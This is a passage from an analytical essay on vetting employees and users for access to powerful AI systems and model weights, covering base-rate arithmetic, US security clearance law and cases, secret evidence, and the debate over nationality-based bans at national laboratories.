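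Even repeated formal checks can miss a person in serious trouble. Aaron Alexis, who worked for a US defence contractor, passed several background investigations and kept his clearance. In September 2013 he shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. Herbig reports that he had spoken to medical and security staff about his mental health in the month before the shooting.

### What checks can show about a user

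A developer usually knows much less about a customer than about an employee. It may also know less about what share of customers have bad intent, since a programme that offers help with cyberattacks will attract some attackers. The usual checks cover identity, employment and stated purpose. Passing a check is evidence of good intent only to the extent that honest users are more likely to pass it than dishonest ones.

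A photo ID and a live selfie can link an account to a real person. This makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name, and gives the police someone to look for if an attack occurs. The check may therefore deter an amateur, but a criminal with genuine ID can also pass it.

An employment record can confirm that a person has an ordinary professional reason to want a capability and that their employer supervises the work. It is better evidence of future conduct when the past conduct closely resembles it. The National Research Council found no tested theory that would let an examiner infer from past drug use, for example, that someone would reveal secrets. Ten years of finding software flaws and reporting them responsibly is better evidence about a security researcher, because an access programme would give them the chance to do the same thing again, although it cannot rule out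 that they will soon accept a bribe.

A stated purpose is the easiest of the three to fake. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, ten are attackers. If 980 of the 990 honest applicants and nine of the ten attackers write an acceptable explanation, the share of attackers falls only from 1 per cent of all applicants to 0.9 per cent of those who pass.

An applicant's stated purpose becomes more useful after approval, because the developer can compare it with what the user does. If someone applied to test their own company's payment system and then asks how to enter a hospital's network, the developer has a good reason to intervene. The developer can make this comparison only if it can review the user's requests.

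### Vetting by software

Thorough checks take time, and institutions often have too few people to do them. A US inspector general's report of May 2025 found that the Pentagon had not asked for enough staff to review disclosures from academics or oversee more than 27,000 research awards. Military Times reported that two people had the job. If each worked 2,000 hours a year, they could together spend about nine minutes a year on each award.

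The disclosures were supposed to reveal foreign funding and outside jobs, but about 80 per cent of the Air Force transactions that the inspector general sampled lacked documents that could show such ties. In January 2026 the Pentagon directed its digital and AI office to find tools for automated vetting and continuous monitoring. It also ordered a review of past research, including cases that a House committee had identified partly with AI.

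That committee's report, published in September 2025, shows how such tools can make mistakes. It named a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of a collection of nine essays, although the laboratory had supported only one of them, which had no American authors or federal funding. It also treated a paper by an author with ties to the Chinese military as a Pentagon-funded project, although the paper only cited work that the US military had funded.

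An analyst who opened the papers could have caught both mistakes. But human investigators made the same kinds of error in earlier cases against scientists, according to Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities, which represents research universities. He told Military Times that they had, for example, treated joint authorship as proof of direct contact, or an old affiliation as current. Software that learns from publication records can repeat these assumptions across thousands of people.

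David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the agency that screens people for US security clearances, defends the tools by saying that they only support human analysts, who then assess context and intent. This division of labour is reasonable because a computer can compare thousands of disclosure forms with a list of banned organisations much faster than a person can. Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst who wants tighter research security, would use AI for this kind of work, but warns that some harmful ties are not recorded in machine-readable form.

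Whether analysts can exercise judgement depends on how many cases the software flags. If it flagged 5 per cent of the 27,000 awards, two reviewers would have about three hours for each. If it flagged 20 per cent, they would have about 45 minutes, which is little time to trace a funding chain through documents in Chinese. Analysts who review only flagged cases also cannot catch dangerous ones that the software misses.

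The Transportation Department tries to limit the workload by screening researchers only after their grant applications are shortlisted. Neil Chaudhry, its senior AI adviser, said in October 2026 that its tools check for links to Chinese Communist Party leaders or Russian oligarchs, including through layers of investment funds, and do not select people by nationality. According to The Vanguard USA, the tool is missing from the department's latest public inventory of its AI uses. The Pentagon does not disclose the criteria or weights in its threat assessments. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate either department's false positive rate.

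### A closer look instead of exclusion

Defenders of screening can reasonably answer the base-rate objection by saying that a flag need not lead to anyone losing their job or access. Investigators can use flags to decide where to look, and a low hit rate may be acceptable for that purpose. Similarly, doctors sometimes give many people a cheap test, then give a more accurate one to those who test positive, knowing that some of them won't have the disease.

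If a closer look takes 20 hours per employee, investigating the 254 people flagged in the 5,000-person example would take about 5,100 hours, or roughly two and a half years of one investigator's time. An AI company might well consider that time well spent if it found four disloyal employees, especially if one of them could copy its most capable model.

Screening helped catch Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who was selling secrets to Russia when he failed a routine polygraph in October 1995. The failure prompted surveillance and an investigation of his travel and finances, and the FBI arrested him in November 1996. According to Herbig, he had received more than $300,000. The polygraph alone would have been a poor reason to dismiss him, but it led investigators to evidence that was strong enough without it. We can't tell from one success how many loyal officers went through a similar investigation.

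The National Research Council advised that if agencies used the polygraph at all, a failed test should trigger a detailed investigation and should not by itself justify action against an employee. But the committee also noted that doctors can often follow a doubtful result with a much more accurate test, while no such test exists for disloyalty. A closer look at someone's finances and contacts may settle the matter or may only produce more ambiguous facts.

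The effects of screening also depend on how the developer treats employees while it investigates them. If it suspends all 250 loyal employees for three months, it loses more than 60 years of work, and some of them may leave for good. If it lets everyone under investigation keep working under closer supervision, it loses much less work but gives the four disloyal employees more time to do harm. It could reduce that risk by temporarily withdrawing only the most dangerous permissions, such as the ability to copy weights.

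A closer look will often find nothing incriminating about a loyal employee, but it may also find nothing about a careful spy, so the employer has to decide how much proof it needs before it acts.

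## What do institutions do with a suspicion they cannot prove?

Suppose a former colleague tells an AI company that one of its engineers has twice met a foreign intelligence officer. The colleague may be mistaken or spiteful, and there is no other witness. No prosecutor could win a case on this evidence, but the company still has to decide whether to let the engineer keep handling model weights.

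### Why refusal needs less proof than punishment

A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt because a wrong conviction can put an innocent person in prison. The judge in Ding's case threw out seven espionage convictions because the evidence that he intended to help the Chinese state was too weak. An employer can keep someone away from its model weights on much weaker evidence, because the person stays free and nobody can recover the weights once a thief has copied them.

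A simple calculation shows how far apart the two standards can be. Let *p* be the chance that a person would misuse access, *H* the harm they would do, and *C* the cost of refusing someone harmless. On average, refusal does less damage than trust when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If a theft would be 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, an AI company should refuse access to anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of using it to steal. Criminal law treats wrongly punishing someone as the worse error. An old legal maxim holds that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

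A company with a 1 per cent threshold would refuse all 254 people flagged in the earlier example of 5,000 employees, although about 250 of them are loyal. It would refuse even more people if it counted only its own costs, such as hiring a replacement, and ignored the engineer's lost career. A right to be given reasons and to reply helps correct this, because it makes the institution consider the person it is about to refuse.

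### The American clearance rules

US agencies decide who may see classified information under the 13 *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (Security Executive Agent Directive 4, 2017). The guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. They do not bind private companies vetting their own staff, but the proposal in Just Security would have AI developers adapt them.

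Each guideline lists facts that may count against an applicant and facts that may outweigh them. The main text of the SL5 standard leaves open the case of an applicant whose brother works in the Chinese civil service. Under the foreign influence guideline, her contact with him is a concern if it creates a heightened risk that someone could manipulate or pressure her. The official considers which country he lives in and whether that country targets Americans for their secrets. The official may count in her favour that the brother's job is unlikely ever to force her to choose between him and the United States, or that her American ties are deep enough that she would choose the United States.

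The official then weighs all the reliable information about her, good and bad, an approach called the whole-person concept. If she once broke a rule, the official considers how serious the breach was, how old she was, whether she reported it herself and whether she is likely to do it again. The official has to reach what the directive calls an overall common-sense judgement, without a points system.

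In US security clearance decisions, any doubt "shall be resolved in favor of the national security". An official may approve an applicant only if her access is clearly consistent with American interests, so she is refused if the evidence is evenly balanced. This rule is in tension with the whole-person concept, which allows officials to forgive a great deal. Almost nobody with a brother in China could remove every doubt about him, so the result depends on how much doubt the official will tolerate.

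The directive bars officials from drawing a negative conclusion about someone solely because they have had mental health counselling, and from acting against anyone solely on an examiner's reading of polygraph charts. However, it creates no right that an applicant could enforce in court.

An applicant's procedural rights come mainly from Executive Order 12968 of 1995. The agency must explain a refusal in writing, in as much detail as national security permits. The applicant can ask for the documents behind it, hire a lawyer at their own expense, reply in writing and appear in person. They can then appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. The agency's head can withhold any of these protections by certifying that providing it would damage national security.

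Contesting a security clearance decision can take longer than most AI companies would hold a job open. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 22-01176* (2024), which concerned an applicant's finances and drug use, the appeal board ruled 20 months after the Pentagon issued its statement of reasons in July 2022.

### Greene and Egan

William Greene was an aeronautical engineer and the general manager of a company that made flight simulators and rocket launchers for the US Navy. In 1951 a military board revoked his clearances because he had associated with Communists and visited the Russian embassy in the 1940s. Greene replied that the Communists were friends of his former wife and that he had gone to the embassy to sell his company's products. Senior colleagues confirmed his reason for the visits, and a review board restored part of his access. In April 1953 the navy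 secretary barred him again without a hearing. His employer had no other work for him and let him go, and he could not find another job in his field.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) describes how officials questioned William Greene, a defence contractor's employee, using confidential reports that he never saw. One report quoted an old friend who thought Greene had come under the influence of his wife's "wild theories". Greene could not question the friend, and the review board had not met the informants either. The Court held that the Defense Department could not take away his job in this way unless the president or Congress had explicitly authorised hearings without cross-examination. It did not decide whether the Constitution would permit such hearings. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an order that gave contractors' employees a right to cross-examine witnesses,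 with exceptions for some confidential informants.

Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a base that repaired Trident nuclear submarines. In 1983 the Navy refused him a clearance because of convictions for assault and illegal possession of a gun, two earlier convictions that he had left off a form, and past drinking problems. Like Greene, Egan received reasons and could reply, but he also had a chance to inspect all the relevant evidence. Every job at the base was sensitive, so the Navy dismissed him. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees.

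In *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, the Supreme Court decided by five votes to three that the board could not review the merits of the refusal. The board could check whether the Navy had really refused the clearance, whether the job required one, whether the Navy had followed the proper procedure, and whether transferring Egan was feasible. Blackmun (1988), writing for the majority, reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about someone's behaviour and that outsiders lack the expertise to second-guess it. Nobody has a right to a clearance, and the prediction may rest on something other than conduct, such as having close relatives in a hostile country.

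The two bodies also used different standards of proof. The board upholds a dismissal if the evidence shows that the agency's case is more likely than not to be true. If it applied that test to clearances, an agency might have to trust someone it considered 30 per cent likely to betray secrets. Blackmun wrote that clearance decisions should err, if they must, on the side of denial.

The three dissenters accepted the need to protect secrets but thought the board could do so by examining sensitive documents in private. They objected that an employee could now lose a job over a false allegation without any hearing on whether it was true.

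### How far courts may go

*Egan* interpreted a statute about one review board, but officials have cited it to claim broad and even unchecked presidential power over national security, as Fisher (2009) noted in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*.

The federal appeals court in Washington has since extended the rule to constitutional claims. The FBI revoked Jason Lee's clearance after he failed three polygraph tests, then dismissed him. He argued that the real reasons were his race, his national origin and something he had said. Writing for a unanimous court, Katsas (2024) held that *Egan* prevented judges from considering these claims. Congress could change the rule, but the law blog Notice & Comment explained that under the ruling it would have to do so in clear terms.

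Courts in Washington can still review how an agency reached its decision. Employees have been able to challenge questions that might force them to incriminate themselves, and to sue over a colleague who knowingly gave investigators false information. In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, challenged the revocation of his security clearance. Agencies had revoked it on the president's instructions without assessing him individually. Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the revocation because Zaid was challenging the lack of an assessment rather than the result of one.

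An agency is therefore safer in court if it investigates someone, gives reasons and reaches an unfair conclusion than if it skips the investigation, which is a strange incentive. Even this limited review may not last, because the government has appealed against Ali's order. In related cases about law firms, a government lawyer told the appeals court in May that judges could not review a president's revocation of a clearance, even if the reason was race or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek (2026), in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). The appeals court had apparently not ruled by 19 November, when a former solicitor general told a reporter that he could imagine those cases reaching the Supreme Court (Simson (2026), in *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*).

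### Secret evidence

Sometimes an institution cannot reveal its evidence without revealing where it came from. If only three people knew about a meeting, telling an engineer under suspicion that someone reported it could expose a source in a foreign intelligence service, and perhaps get that person killed. If the engineer is a spy, the disclosure would also give them a chance to destroy evidence. But if the source lied or confused two people with similar names, the engineer may be the only person who can show that the report is wrong.

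Britain tries to deal with this through special advocates, which Parliament introduced for immigration cases in 1997 and later extended to other proceedings. A special advocate is a security-cleared barrister who represents the affected person's interests in hearings that the person and their own lawyers may not attend. The advocate sees the secret material, argues for more of it to be released, and challenges whatever stays secret.

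The advocate can speak freely with the person only before seeing the secret material. Afterwards, the advocate generally needs the court's permission to communicate with them about the case, because a question could reveal secret information. The advocate can point out that two intelligence reports contradict each other, but cannot ask the engineer where she was on 4 March without that permission. In 2011 a large group of special advocates told the government that closed hearings were inherently unfair.

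In *Home Secretary v. AF* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that a special advocate was not always enough. AF was under a control order, which restricted his movements and contacts because the government suspected him of involvement in terrorism. Following a ruling by the European Court of Human Rights, the Lords held that he had to know enough about the allegations to give his lawyers effective instructions. The government could withhold sources and details, but it could not rely on secret evidence for the decisive part of its case while disclosing only general assertions. The government then revoked AF's order rather than disclose more.

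*ZZ* (2013) concerned a citizen of both France and Algeria whom Britain had refused to readmit on security grounds. The European Union's Court of Justice held that he had to be told at least the essence of the reasons, although the evidence could remain secret.

A statement that the engineer "has associated with persons of concern" would probably fail this test. A statement that she "met a foreign official in Vienna in March and discussed the company's data centres" might pass, because she could reply with her travel records or explain that the official was a conference speaker.

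However, these rulings do not extend to every security decision. Britain's Home Office withdrew immigration officer Kashif Tariq's clearance after police arrested his brother and cousin over a suspected terrorist plot. Nobody accused Tariq of taking part, but officials worried that others might try to influence him. He claimed discrimination, and in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not always have to give him the essence of its secret case. The judges treated a claim about employment differently from a restriction on a person's liberty. Someone who loses a clearance may therefore learn less than someone under a control order, even though the decision could end a career.

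### Answering an accusation about the future

Even with full disclosure, nobody can prove that they will never betray a trust. The engineer can show that she was not in Vienna in March, but not that she would resist if someone threatened her parents next year. In 1954 a board recommended against restoring the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's clearance even though it found him loyal.

A prediction about a person usually rests on factual claims, which the person can answer. A prediction that an employee may be open to pressure might depend on claims that her brother is an official, that she sends him money, and that she hid this from her employer. She may be able to show that her brother has retired, that the money paid for their mother's care, and that the form didn't ask about it. She can also change some of the facts, for example by selling a property abroad or agreeing to report future contacts.

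Alfozan's lawyers could offer innocent explanations for his plane ticket and the devices in his home because prosecutors had described them in open court. If an employer had noted the same facts in a file without telling him, he might never have known that they needed explaining.

A suspected person's reply is a limited test of honesty, because a trained spy will have a good story. But an explanation that someone can check against evidence, such as bank records, helps an innocent person more than a spy. If the institution has only a general unease, the person has nothing to reply to, and nobody else can judge whether the unease is reasonable.

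### Private employees and users

Staff at AI companies usually have fewer rights than applicants for a security clearance. Most private employers in the United States can dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not illegal, such as race. If a company quietly moves an engineer off a sensitive project, she may not know that anyone suspects her. Users' rights depend mainly on the developer's terms, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises to tell people why it refused them access.

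Under California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that pays an outside agency to report on a job candidate's character or way of life must tell the candidate, get consent and offer a copy of the report. The candidate can then dispute mistakes. The law matters to the AI industry because many of its companies are in California.

Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group to counter economic espionage, wants Congress to override the California law. In his *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (Lyons, 2026), he argues that technology companies need federal authority to check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence. Without such checks, a company may have no way to learn that a new employee draws a second salary from a programme with ties to the Chinese military. He thinks the California law in effect prevents these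 checks because companies would have to show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns, which they should not do.

He has a point, because a foreign intelligence service could learn from a report how investigators found a suspicious payment and hide the next one better. Companies that expect to hand over a report may also ask for a bland one or not commission one at all.

But the law allows the checks, and it is narrower than his description suggests. Agencies can generally leave the identities of people they interviewed out of the candidate's copy. A company that does its own research has to share the public records it found, but not its analysts' conclusions. The notice and consent rules do not apply when an employer commissions a report because it suspects misconduct. That exception is more useful after a tip about a current employee than in routine screening of candidates.

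Overriding California's law would not be enough for Lyons, because the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act generally requires an employer to give a candidate a copy of an outside agency's report before rejecting them based on it. Congress would have to change that law too, for candidates in every state.

The best argument for keeping the right to a copy is that background reports contain mistakes, and the candidate is often the person best able to spot them. Many Chinese researchers have the same name when written in Latin letters, so an agency can easily attribute one person's military affiliation to another. Lyons himself says that researchers in China's talent programmes, which recruit scientists abroad, often do not know that the sponsoring organisation works for the Chinese government. Such a candidate needs to see the finding to explain it, and an honest one might then leave the programme.

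Congress could protect sensitive methods without removing the right altogether. It could let companies withhold how an investigator found a tie but require them to disclose the tie itself.

### Responses short of exclusion

An institution can often reduce the risk without removing the person, an option left out of the calculation at the start of this section. Suppose again that the engineer has a 1.6 per cent chance of being disloyal, and that a theft would be 99 times as bad as a wrongful exclusion. If a wrongful exclusion counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is about 1.6 from full access and about 1 from exclusion. If supervision prevented nine-tenths of the harm from theft and harmed a loyal engineer a fifth as much as exclusion would, its expected harm would be about 0.36. The numbers are invented, but supervision can be the best choice even when it is imperfect.

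Under the Security Executive Agent's rules, American clearance officials can approve someone whose case still raises concerns, on condition that the person accepts extra monitoring, restricted access, regular financial statements or counselling. They can also waive a serious concern if the benefit of the person's work clearly outweighs it. US procurement law contains a similar idea for suppliers. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic's products in March, it formally found that no "less intrusive measures" were reasonably available, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

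An AI company could let the engineer keep her job but remove her permission to copy weights. This would disrupt her work little if she rarely copies them, but a lot if her research depends on it. Colleagues may also guess why she has lost access. A company that rates jobs by sensitivity, as the SL5 draft does with its SenL levels, could move her down a level while it investigates. The Navy similarly let Egan keep working while he was under investigation but did not allow him to board submarines.

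Supervision lets an employee under suspicion continue the same work with a second person present or with closer logging. It slows her down and exposes more of her working life to the security team. If the company supervises only people with relatives in certain countries, they bear a burden their colleagues do not. Requiring two people for every operation on the model weights avoids this unequal treatment but costs the company more.

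A time limit keeps a temporary restriction from becoming permanent. The company could restore access after 60 days unless it found something new, and require a senior manager to sign any extension. Without a deadline, a delay can have the same effect as a refusal. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) describes a former homeland security employee who alleged that his clearance had stalled in retaliation for a disability complaint. An appeals court ruled against him because *Egan* limits review of such decisions. But an automatic deadline also helps a spy who behaves well until it passes.

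Reassigned employees keep their salary, but their career may still suffer. An expert in training frontier models who moves to the billing system will soon fall behind, and a small company may have no suitable post. Reassignment is still better than dismissal, especially for someone on a work visa, who may have only 60 days to find another employer. In July a federal appeals court upheld an order protecting intelligence officers whom the government wanted to dismiss because of their work on diversity programmes. The officers had no right to keep their jobs, but Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents targeted* reports that the agencies had to follow their own rules on reassignment and appeal. A private company could write similar rules into its contracts.

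A developer can offer a suspected user a lower access tier, require data retention, or return a list of software flaws without giving direct access to the model. A security researcher who needs to write an exploit still can't do so, but one who only wants to repair code may lose very little.

The institution can also compensate people it wrongly excludes. In the 1950s, a Pentagon programme reimbursed contractors' employees for wages they lost while temporarily without a clearance, if they later received one, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in Greene's case. An AI company that suspends an engineer on a weak suspicion could keep paying her, which would also give it a reason to finish the investigation quickly.

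## Can nationality or affiliation stand in for individual evidence?

On 13 January 2026, eleven Republican senators asked the energy secretary, Chris Wright, to bar Chinese nationals from the sites, information and technology of all 17 national laboratories (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026). The laboratories' work ranges from nuclear weapons to basic physics, and President Trump had recently given them a central part in the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up American AI research. The senators asked for a ban rather than better vetting because they thought no amount of vetting would be enough.

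### The case for a ban

The laboratories approved about 3,200 Chinese nationals for access in fiscal 2024, not counting permanent residents. The senators wrote that the Energy Department's counterintelligence office could not vet so many people. They added that vetting would probably miss ties to the Chinese Communist Party, because China hides them, and that the Chinese state could compel even researchers without such ties to hand over what they learned.

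The January letter does not explain how. In a second letter, which the Office of Senator Mike Lee (2026) published in June, Cotton and Lee said that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every Chinese citizen, wherever they live, to help the intelligence services on demand. In their April letter to AI companies, Senators Grassley and Banks had pointed to relatives and money in China.

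This argument does not depend on any researcher being disloyal. Suppose police in Nanjing visit the parents of an honest physicist in California and ask what their daughter is working on. Vetting would have found no bad intent, because she had none. If she had never had access to anything the police wanted, they would have had less reason to visit. A ban might therefore spare some researchers a terrible choice.

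Paul Dabbar, who managed the laboratories in President Trump's first term, gave a more practical reason at the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources hearing *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025). He testified that his team had found many people at the laboratories working for China, and that officials had since passed much of the power to approve visitors down to individual laboratories. He wanted to reverse the default, so that laboratories would refuse citizens of hostile countries unless a senior official granted a waiver. Such a rule is hard to weaken because a director who wants a talented physicist has to persuade someone outside the laboratory.

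Congress already restricts access by nationality at the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. Since April 2025, citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have needed a waiver to enter the laboratories' non-public areas. Ambrose (2024), in *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*, noted that the rule exempts US permanent residents. The U.S. Senate's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2025), or GATE Act, would cover all 17 national laboratories and add Cuba to the list. To admit a citizen of any of the five countries, the energy secretary would have to consult a senior FBI official, certify that the benefits outweighed the risks, and give Congress the reasons within 30 days.

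A House version followed in August, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). In *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mike Lee, the Senate sponsors blame Democrats on the energy committee for blocking their bill. Both versions will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them.

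Outside the weapons laboratories, officials still decide case by case. The Department of Energy order *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), issued eleven weeks after the senators' first letter, requires a questionnaire and a background check before a Chinese national gets access. If the work involves a technology the department restricts, its counterintelligence office generally does extra vetting, and an under secretary or a delegate makes the decision.

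### How far the argument reaches

The intelligence law is broad, but its penalties are less clear than the senators' argument suggests. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, noted that the law would bring virtually any issue within the realm of intelligence work, which would include AI. Lyons told the Senate that citizens who refuse to cooperate face imprisonment. The law does threaten punishment for "obstructing" intelligence work, but according to an analysis in WITA's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, it doesn't define "obstructing" or distinguish it from failing to help. Citizens who refuse therefore can't be sure of staying out of prison, and that uncertainty may be enough to frighten them into cooperating.

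Enforcement also depends on where the citizen is. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that Chinese laws "may" compel the Chinese staff of American firms in China. Chinese police can arrest an engineer in Shanghai, but to put pressure on one in San Francisco they need other leverage, such as her parents, a flat in China or a planned trip home.

That kind of pressure is real. The Tribune's report on the January letter mentions that the advocacy group Freedom House has repeatedly ranked China among the governments most aggressive in pursuing people abroad. But a person's exposure to it depends more on where their family and property are than on their passport. An American citizen whose parents live in Chengdu is much more exposed than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to Vancouver.

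The FBI treats Chinese espionage as its top counterintelligence priority, but its public page on the threat identifies the adversary as an authoritarian government's programmes and policies, not Chinese people or people of Chinese descent. The senators could reply that a government has to act through people, but the distinction is still useful in practice. If police visit a physicist's parents, she is the person best placed to tell the FBI, and she is more likely to do so if she will not lose her job for reporting it.

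The shortage of investigators is the easiest of the senators' points to answer. If each of the 3,200 approvals took 20 hours to check, 32 investigators could do the work in a year. At 100 hours each, it would take 160 investigators. The department could hire them, or admit fewer people to its most sensitive work. A ban with waivers would still require some investigators to vet the people who applied for waivers.

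A much better argument for relying on nationality is that China may be able to hide a researcher's ties from investigators, in which case a clean record proves little. But a foreign service can hide a citizen's ties too, as Cuba did for more than twenty years with Kendall Myers at the State Department. And if officials treat a clean record as a sign of skilful concealment, an honest applicant has no way to reassure them.

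Anna Puglisi, a former US counterintelligence officer for East Asia, testified alongside Dabbar and agreed that the pressure on Chinese researchers is immense. But she told the senators that China would benefit if the United States closed its doors, and also if it ignored the problem.

### Two thousand colleagues

In the earlier example, a developer had 5,000 employees, five of them disloyal. Suppose that 2,000 of the employees share a nationality, and that four of the disloyal ones are among them. One in 500 people in the group is then disloyal, compared with one in 3,000 of everyone else. Nationality is real evidence here, since people in the group are six times as likely to be disloyal. But a ban on the group would exclude 499 loyal people for every disloyal one.

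Excluding the group would remove four disloyal employees and 1,996 loyal ones, and would miss the fifth insider. If *H* is the harm that one insider would do and *C* the cost of excluding one loyal person, the exclusion does more good than harm only when

4*H* > 1,996*C*, or *H* > 499*C*

The company in the earlier calculation, which considered a theft 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, would therefore keep the group, but a more worried company might ban it. If each wrongful exclusion cost the company and the employee a total of $1 million, the ban would be worthwhile when each insider would otherwise do more than $499 million of damage. Someone who copied a frontier model's weights might well do that much.

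The harm from excluding a loyal researcher also depends on what she does next. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, and calls China their main alternative destination. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, wants tighter controls in sensitive dual-use fields but argues that exclusion by nationality would push talent elsewhere and speed up China's own research. If an engineer dismissed for her nationality joined a Chinese developer, she would take with her some of the knowledge that her dismissal was meant to keep from China.

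The calculation also assumes that foreign intelligence services would not adapt. If they responded to the ban by recruiting two of the remaining 3,000 employees, the ban would prevent only two betrayals on balance, and preventing each one would have to justify 998 wrongful exclusions. Geraldine Richmond, an American chemist who held a similar post to Dabbar's under President Biden, told the hearing that someone had also tried to recruit her, offering $40,000 for an hour's work.

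Nationality can also mislead about which government a person serves. Senator Martin Heinrich reminded the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, who helped build the first atomic bomb, came from countries the United States was at war with. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union, was a German-born British citizen.

A ban modelled on export law would catch even fewer insiders, because that law does not count permanent residents as "foreign persons". Suppose 900 of the 2,000 are permanent residents, including two of the four disloyal employees. The company would exclude 1,100 people, 1,098 of them loyal, and three of the five insiders would remain.

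The GATE Act's sponsors accept this limit. Their bill exempts permanent residents, and Cotton told the hearing that he did not mean them. Yet a permanent resident from China is still a Chinese citizen, so the intelligence law applies to her as much as to a colleague on a work visa. There are sensible reasons to treat her differently, since she has probably lived in the United States for longer and can stay if she quarrels with her government or loses her job. But these are facts about her ties and circumstances, and many visa holders could offer similar ones if an official asked.

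Narrower criteria could often do better, such as restricting which jobs members of the group can hold rather than whether they can be employed at all. If only 50 people can copy the weights and 20 of them belong to the group, the company could move those 20 to other work. That would be far less disruptive than dismissing 2,000 people and would address the worst harm. But if those 20 are no more likely to be disloyal than the rest of the group, there is only about a 4 per cent chance that at least one of them is an insider. Requiring two people for every operation on the weights would also cover the other 30.

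Another approach is to look for a particular kind of affiliation, such as undisclosed paid work for a foreign state. Suppose investigators check all 5,000 employees and find signs of such work in four of the five insiders, including the one outside the group, and in 40 loyal people. Excluding these 44 people would remove as many insiders as the ban did, but it would exclude ten loyal people for each insider instead of 499.

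If the insiders hid their ties so well that investigators found only one, the company would remove that insider and 40 loyal people. It would still treat far fewer loyal people unjustly for each insider it caught, but four insiders would remain instead of one. A company that feared a single theft most might then prefer the ban, so the choice depends heavily on how often investigators can find a hidden tie. The senators are pessimistic about this, but their letters contain no estimate.

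Another advantage of affiliation over nationality is that people can usually change their affiliations. Dabbar testified that when he took office, the department's rules allowed laboratory researchers to work for China at the same time. He banned participation in foreign talent programmes. A researcher could comply by leaving the programme, but to comply with a nationality ban she would have to acquire another citizenship, which can take many years.

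### The dispute over group statistics

Some people would object to the ban even if the arithmetic favoured it, because it judges 1,996 people by what four others did. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer rejects this as a general objection in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), which defends acting on generalisations that hold for a group but not for every member. American airline pilots, for example, had to retire at 60 at the time, although many could have flown safely for longer. Individual tests would also have produced errors, and a fixed age protected pilots from an examiner's prejudices.

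Schauer also doubts that individual evidence is as individual as it seems. A court that believes an eyewitness relies on a generalisation about how often people see correctly in such conditions. An official who worries about an applicant's brother in the Chinese civil service relies on a generalisation about people with such brothers. On this view, the official is generalising about a group just as the senators are, though the group is smaller.

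But he does not defend every accurate generalisation. People tend to give race and ethnicity more weight than the evidence supports, so he thinks it can be right to forbid using them even if they have some predictive value. This matters for nationality too. Colleagues see each other's names and faces but rarely their passports, so a rule about Chinese citizens can easily make them suspicious of Chinese Americans.

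The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson explains in "Liability and Individualized Evidence" (1986) why a statistic may be insufficient even when it makes a conclusion probable. In her example, a taxi forces a driver off the road at night. Red Cab owns six in ten of the town's taxis and Green Cab owns the rest, so Red Cab is probably responsible. Yet it seems wrong to make Red Cab pay on that evidence alone. Thomson says this is because the number of red taxis has no suitable causal connection with the accident. If a witness saw a red taxi, the taxi would have caused the witness's evidence. Without such a connection, a correct verdict against Red Cab would be a matter of luck.

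Ding's uploads were individual evidence in Thomson's sense, because they were part of the theft itself. The proportion of disloyal people among an engineer's compatriots isn't connected in this way to anything she has done. If the developer dismissed all 2,000 and one of them turned out to be a spy, it would have been right about that person only by luck.

One difficulty in applying this to vetting is that Thomson is mainly concerned with who is responsible for a past event, while vetting is about what someone may do later, and a future theft has left no evidence. But a motive can also be causally connected to a later act. A threat against an engineer's parents could cause her to steal, so it would be individual evidence about her. Her nationality shows only that a government might have a way to threaten her, not whether it has done so or ever will.

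Schauer seems right that all evidence rests on generalisations, but a secret second salary changes the odds far more than nationality does, and the employee can explain the salary. Thomson's argument is strongest against treating a group statistic as a finding about a person. The January letter comes close to doing this when it describes Chinese nationals as people "who will turn everything they know over to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party.

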